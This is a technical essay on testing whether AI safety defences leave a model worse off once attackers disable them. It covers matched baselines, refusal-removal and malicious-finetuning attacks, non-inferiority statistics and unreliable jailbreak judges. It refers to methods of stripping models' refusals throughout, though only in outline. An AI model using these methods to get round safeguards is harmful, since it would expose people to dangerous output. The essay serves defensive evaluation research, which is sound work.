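Most tests of a defence measure how well it works by comparing the defended model with the original. To find out whether the model is worse off once attackers disable the defence, developers also need to test it with the defence disabled, using a fair baseline and enough prompts to rule out a small increase in harm. There seems to be no standard procedure for this, but researchers who study attacks have already developed most of the methods it would need.

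### Which versions to compare

A good starting point is to test the original and defended models, each with and without an attack, as Russinovich did in *Fool's Gold*. He needed all four conditions because his defence takes effect only after an attack removes the model's refusals, when it makes the model's answers unreliable. During training, software simulates the removal of refusals, and the model learns to include a critical error in its answers to hazardous requests while in that state. Separate penalties keep the untampered model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original's.

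The table gives the share of attacked models' answers that a judge considered fatally flawed, for five of the eight models he tested.

| Model | Original, attacked | Defended, attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 83.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 71.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% | 58.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | 27.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed his criteria) | 13.6% | 20.2% | 6.6 points |

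The defence raised the rate of fatal errors less than half as much on gpt-oss-20b as on Qwen3.5-122B. Without the attacked originals for comparison, it would seem to work better on gpt-oss-20b, because that model already made fatal errors in 45% of its answers when attacked without the defence.

Russinovich also checked every attack before looking at the defence's results. An attack counted only if, after it, the model refused at most 20% of test requests, gave incoherent answers to at most 25%, and complied with harmful requests. If an attack failed these checks, he looked for a stronger one instead of crediting the defence. This rule is worth copying because a failed attack makes any defence look good.

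Developers should test three versions of the model: the baseline, the defended model, and the defended model with its mechanism switched off. Testing each with and without an attack makes six conditions. None of the backtracking experiments tested a model under attack with its reset token blocked. Ordinary refusals have no separate part to switch off, so removing them is both the attack and the switch-off, and four conditions are enough.

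*Fool's Gold* includes something close to the missing condition, in which an attacker gets past refusals with a prompt and leaves the weights alone, so the trained errors should stay dormant. On the defended Qwen3-14B, 18.6% of the answers obtained this way were fatally flawed, compared with 20.0% for the original model. By this measure, the dormant defence gave no protection and did no noticeable damage.

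### A baseline with the same training

The baseline needs the same amount of training and the same settings as the defended model, as well as the same data. Another test in *Fool's Gold* shows why. An attacker gave the attacked, defended Qwen3-14B further training on outside information to repair its answers, after which it got 38.0% of the critical details right. The attacked original got 37.9% after the same further training, so the fallback gap on this measure was practically zero. Without that training, the attacked original got 52.6%. Using that figure as the baseline would have made the effect of the repair training look like lasting protection of more than 14 points.

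The 52.6% still matters for monotonicity because an attacker who has the undefended model has no reason to train it if training makes its answers worse. So developers should keep both baselines.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a defence called Patcher. It compares Patcher with three earlier defences and with plain safety training, after an attacker has trained each model on data that includes harmful examples. Many tests of defences lack this comparison. The table gives attack success rates on one set of harmful requests.

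| Training before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% |
| Booster | 57.4% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% |
| TAR | 91.2% |
| Patcher | 18.2% |

The full comparison of TAR and Vaccine with plain safety training covers nine combinations of attack data and test requests. TAR did worse than plain training in all nine, and Vaccine did worse in eight and the same in the other. Without the plain-training baseline, both defences would only have looked weak.

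These figures justify testing the two defences again, but they don't show whether the defences are harmful in general. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and researchers who introduce a new method have less reason to find the best settings for competing methods. Vaccine was also designed mainly for attacks that adjust a model in a more limited way.

### The checks and where they come from

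Much of the protocol comes from two checklists for image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) lists mistakes that had made weak defences look strong. Croce and colleagues later extended that advice to defences that do extra computation on each image. Both checklists mainly test whether a defence works. The table lists the checks in order and shows which are established practice and which are only proposed.

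| Check | Sign of a problem | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Run attacks in both directions | An attack does better on the defended or switched-off model | Established, though less often run in reverse |
| Weaken the mechanism by degrees | Harm rises above the baseline at some setting | Established for checking attacks; looking for a crossing is a proposal |
| Compare at equal search cost | The same effort produces more successes | Established |
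| Count individual prompts | Prompts that were safe become unsafe | Paired tests are established; reviewing each changed prompt is a proposal |
| Measure other risks | Another risk rises and stays high | Established for working defences; a proposal for switched-off ones |
| Test for non-inferiority | The data can't rule out an unacceptable increase | Established in medical trials; a proposal for this use |

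Before testing, developers should write down who could switch the mechanism off and what else that person could do. A customer who can change a setting may not have access to the weights, which would let them do far more. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating the attacker's abilities precisely, because an attack that goes beyond them doesn't show that the defence failed at its stated purpose. They also warn against following their evaluation checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

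### Running attacks in both directions

Carlini and colleagues recommend preparing attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the undefended baseline, and then trying them on the defended model. Attacks are often easier to prepare on the similar model, because a defence can hide the signals that guide an attacker's search without removing the weakness. Croce and colleagues add that testers should check directly that the defended model does better than the underlying model.

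Developers should also test the baseline with the attacks they prepared for the defended and switched-off models. Otherwise, they might blame the defence for a weakness that the baseline shares.

For one of the image defences that Croce and colleagues retested, the conclusion depended on which model the attack images were prepared against. The underlying model had a robust accuracy of 63.0%. The defence appeared to raise this to 65.9% when the images were prepared against the underlying model, but accuracy was only 61.1% when they were prepared against a faster version of the defence.

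Results from several attacks should be combined prompt by prompt. If harm(x, a) is 1 when attack a gets a harmful reply to request x and 0 otherwise, the combined harm rate is

H = average over requests x of [ max over attacks a of harm(x, a) ].

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of requests, with no overlap. Reporting only the best single attack gives a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%. Adding attacks can raise this combined rate but never lower it, so every model must be tested with the same attacks and the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a model can look worse only because it was attacked more.

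Some simple checks can reveal a broken attack. If doubling the length of the search produces many more successes, the original search was too short. If the defence involves random choices, the attack should work when testers fix those choices. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means something is wrong with the attack.

### Weakening the mechanism by degrees

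Carlini and colleagues suggest setting a defence's adjustable constants to values that should make it weak, and checking that attacks then succeed. They also suggest removing the defensive components while keeping any other changes the developers made. If the model still seems robust, the attack has probably failed for an unrelated reason.

Developers can use the same procedure to find the point where a weakened defence becomes worse than no defence. They would measure harm with the mechanism at full strength, at several weaker settings and completely off, and compare each result with the baseline. The experiment that made the reset token progressively less likely followed this plan but did not test a complete ban, which was the most important setting.

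In Merchan and colleagues' adaptive attack on refusal, the defended model did better than the original when the attack removed one direction but worse when it removed four. Testing only one of these settings would have missed the reversal.

Harm need not rise steadily as a defence is weakened, so a partly disabled defence could be worse than one that is fully on or fully off. Developers should prepare a new attack for each level of weakening they test, because the best attack on the full defence may not work well on a weakened one. If any level appears more harmful than having no defence, they should repeat the test on new prompts. When ten levels are compared and results vary randomly, the worst one will often look worse than it is.

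### Equal effort and individual prompts

A defence that makes attacks easier to find may show no effect after a single attempt or after a very long search. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time on the baseline and 2% of the time on the switched-off model. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the success rate of a single attempt.

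| Attempts | Baseline | Switched off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 0.7 points |

Developers should compare the whole curve, because the gap is large only in the middle. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar curves for image attacks, plotting attack success against the size of the permitted change. For a language model, the number of attempts should include automatic retries. Developers should also record computing time, because it can differ greatly between two attacks with the same number of attempts.

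Overall rates can also hide changes in both directions. For example, the baseline and the switched-off model might each give unsafe replies to 50 of 1,000 prompts, with only 20 of those prompts in common. The fallback gap is then zero, yet 30 prompts have gone from safe to unsafe. If most of the 30 concern one subject, such as self-harm, the defence may have left the model weaker on that subject.

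Some of these changes will be due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the baseline twice shows how many chance changes to expect. If 28 prompts go from safe to unsafe between two runs of the same model, finding 30 with the defence switched off is unremarkable.

If b prompts are unsafe only with the switched-off model and c are unsafe only with the baseline, then with n prompts in all,

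fallback gap = (b − c) / n,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n.

The exact McNemar test uses only b and c to calculate how often chance would split the changed prompts at least as unevenly as observed. Russinovich reports a comparison of this kind, in which an expert judged answers from attacked versions of Qwen3-14B with and without the defence, not knowing which model had written each answer. Of the 28 pairs with different verdicts, 22 went one way and 6 the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.4% of the time. The difference was no longer significant when only the answers that the expert saw first were counted.

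### Measuring other risks

A model can return to its original rate of unsafe output and still be worse in some other way. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes Amulet, free software for testing such side effects, with modules for three risks to security, four to privacy and one to fairness. A developer can apply a defence against one risk and then run the tests for the others on the same model. Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 existing software libraries and found none that did this across different kinds of risk.

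Amulet doesn't provide a switched-off condition, but a developer could run its tests separately on the baseline, defended and switched-off models. To test a chatbot, the developer would need to add measures such as the unsafe rate, because most of Amulet's tests are for models that classify images or tables of data, and its extension to a 3-billion-parameter language model uses that model to classify text.

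General-purpose tests can also miss risks specific to a particular defence. For example, false instructions might be more dangerous than correct ones if following them causes an accident. Russinovich found that errors made 6.9% of outputs from attacked, defended models potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% for attacked models without the defence. He also notes that innocent people who use a modified copy of a defended model could receive confident falsehoods. If a test counted only usable harmful instructions, the defence would appear successful despite both problems.

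### Showing that a difference is small enough

If researchers find no significant difference between the switched-off model and its baseline, they may simply have used too few prompts. With ten prompts for each model, nearly every defence would pass. A non-inferiority test avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the defence. Before the test, developers choose a margin Δ, the largest increase in harm they would accept. The defence passes only if the data support

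h_off − h_0 < Δ.

In practice, this means that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the fallback gap must lie below the margin.

The refusal-removal results of Abbas and colleagues show how the two approaches differ. The refusal rates after the attack, 20.38% with ordinary safety training and 16.92% with latent adversarial training, differ by about 3.5 points. Treating the two sets of 520 replies as independent, the standard error of this difference is

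√[(0.2038 × 0.7962 + 0.1692 × 0.8308) / 520] ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1.3 to 8.2 points.

Abbas and colleagues call the second model "notably worse", but the interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that. They also don't establish that the training was harmless. The model would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points, because the one-sided upper limit is about 7.4.

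A paired analysis would help, since both models answered the same requests. If 15% of requests had different outcomes for the two models, the interval would narrow to about 0.1 to 6.8 points. That would be just enough to show some loss of refusals, but not enough to show that the loss was under five points.

The number of prompts to plan for depends on the margin. Suppose both models really have the same harm rate p, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. With separate prompts for each model, each needs about

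n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

The number 1.645 comes from the one-sided 95% interval, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing.

| Harm rate | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 235 | 1,470 | 5,870 |
| 20% | 790 | 4,950 | 19,780 |
| 50% | 1,240 | 7,730 | 30,910 |

At a 5% harm rate, testing with a two-point margin takes about 1,470 prompts per model. If the switched-off model is one point worse, which is still within the margin, the number rises to about 6,400. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If their outcomes differ on only 4% of the prompts, about 620 are enough.

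The margin shouldn't be arbitrary. One way to set it is to rearrange the break-even condition for a defence that attackers disable with probability q:

h_off − h_0 < [(1 − q) / q] × (h_0 − h_on).

If a defence lowers harm from 5% to 1% while it is on, the largest acceptable gap between harm with it disabled and the original 5% depends on how often attackers disable it. The limit is four points if they disable it half the time, two points if two-thirds of the time, and one point if 80% of the time. As that share approaches 100%, the acceptable gap approaches zero, and no practical test is large enough to confirm that a defence meets it. Developers who release a model's weights may face this problem. A proof that disabling the defence leaves the model no worse, or a layer that operators can remove completely, is then much more useful than another test.

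Testing against several attacks makes passing harder. If a defence has an 80% chance of passing under each of ten attacks, and the results are independent, it has only about an 11% chance of passing under all ten. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 3,200 prompts per model instead of 1,470. Reporting only the attacks that the defence passed doesn't solve this problem. It is better to choose the attacks and the margin in advance and keep a set of prompts for a single final test. Russinovich did something similar. He set prompts aside and scored them once, after he had chosen the final version of each model.

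More prompts also can't correct for differences between training runs. The comparison of Patcher with earlier defences repeated each attack with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. Between seeds, the attack success rate in the table had a standard deviation of 2.3 points for plain safety training and 6.4 for Booster. If the standard deviation were 2.3 points for both baseline and defended models, testing a two-point margin would take about 17 training runs of each, however many prompts each run used. A test of one baseline and one defended model supports a conclusion about those two models, but not about the training method.

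### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations depend on telling harmful replies from harmless ones. An automated judge usually does this, and its accuracy is worth checking. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdicts of human annotators on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. Gao didn't tune their prompts, so better wording might have helped.

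Other work has found similar problems with judges. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that plain language models used as judges scored between 0.07 and 0.58 on F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two models.

Suppose a judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. When the true harm rate is h, the measured rate is

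s·h + f·(1 − h).

If s and f are the same for both models, the measured fallback gap is (s − f) times the true one. A judge with s = 65% and f = 5% therefore shrinks every gap to 60% of its true size. A true gap of three points would be measured as 1.8 points and could pass a test with a two-point margin. Such errors make researchers miss some real effects in an ordinary test for differences, but they are more dangerous in a non-inferiority test because they help a harmful defence pass.

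The judge may also make different errors on each model. Suppose both models are harmful 10% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies from each. If it catches 90% of the baseline's harmful replies but only 60% of the switched-off model's, the measured rates are 10.8% and 7.8%, and the switched-off model looks three points safer than the baseline when both are equally harmful. This might happen if a model trained to retract or apologise sometimes writes a sentence of refusal and then gives harmful content anyway. Gao found that putting a single such sentence in front of a harmful reply changed the verdicts of the three general-purpose judges in 39% to 88% of cases.

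Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a case in which the judge reversed a comparison. They ran the same attack on two Llama models with 520 prompts each and gave the replies to eight automated evaluators. The table shows the attack success rates according to two of them and a human annotator.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
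| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only the difference between models found with OpenAI Moderation remained significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but a researcher who used either evaluator alone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer. A defence that only changes how a model words its refusals could cause the same problem.

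Wan and colleagues recommend using several judges, which helps to reveal such disagreements, but judges can agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels from a collection of 6,642 replies to attacks and found cases where the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. Their accuracy was often close to 50% on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, though this was a hard test because another judge had already flagged every reply in the set as harmful. Errors varied with the model and the attack, so a judge that performs well on the baseline may do less well on a model whose defence has been switched off. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test how defences affect judges, but they suspect that some would make the errors worse.

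Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the measured attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed harm. One of Gao's judges had a precision of 94.0% but caught only 17.4% of harmful replies. If it reported a harm rate of 5%, correcting for precision would give 4.7%, while correcting for both errors would give

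5% × 0.940 / 0.174 ≈ 27%.

People should therefore label a sample of replies from each model, including replies that the judge considered safe, without knowing which model wrote them. They can concentrate on replies that the evaluators disagree about. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of 1,040 replies, and 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered successful attacks were among the other 112. People should still label a random sample of the undisputed replies, in case every judge made the same mistake.

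Developers also have to decide what counts as harm. Schwinn and colleagues' annotators counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. *Fool's Gold* gives almost no protection after an attack by that standard, and Russinovich reports that attacks on his defended models succeed nearly 100% of the time when a judge scores compliance. The protection is substantial if only instructions that would work count as harmful, although adjusting the results to match an expert's stricter verdicts roughly halved the estimated gains. Either standard can be reasonable, but developers should choose one before they see the results.

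### Why testing can't prove monotonicity

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack succeeds, and nobody can try every attack. Monotonicity is even harder to establish because it compares the best possible attacks on two models, and the best attack found on each gives only a lower bound on H_0 or H_D. To prove monotonicity, a developer would need an upper bound on H_D that is no higher than a lower bound on H_0. Disproving it requires an upper bound on H_0 that is below a lower bound on H_D. Either way, the upper bound has to come from a mathematical argument or from the design of the system.

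Even testing many attacks gives limited assurance. If 300 attacks chosen at random from some population all do no better on the defended model than on the baseline, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks in that population would do better on the defended model. But attackers don't choose at random, and they need only one attack that works. They can also invent attacks that weren't in the population when the developer ran the test.

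A passed test holds only for the models, attacks, amounts of effort and margin used, so developers should publish these with the result. They should repeat the test when somebody finds a new way to disable the mechanism, or when further training changes the model. To do this they need to keep the matched baseline, because without it nobody can tell whether a new attack exploits the defence or would have worked just as well on a model that never had it.
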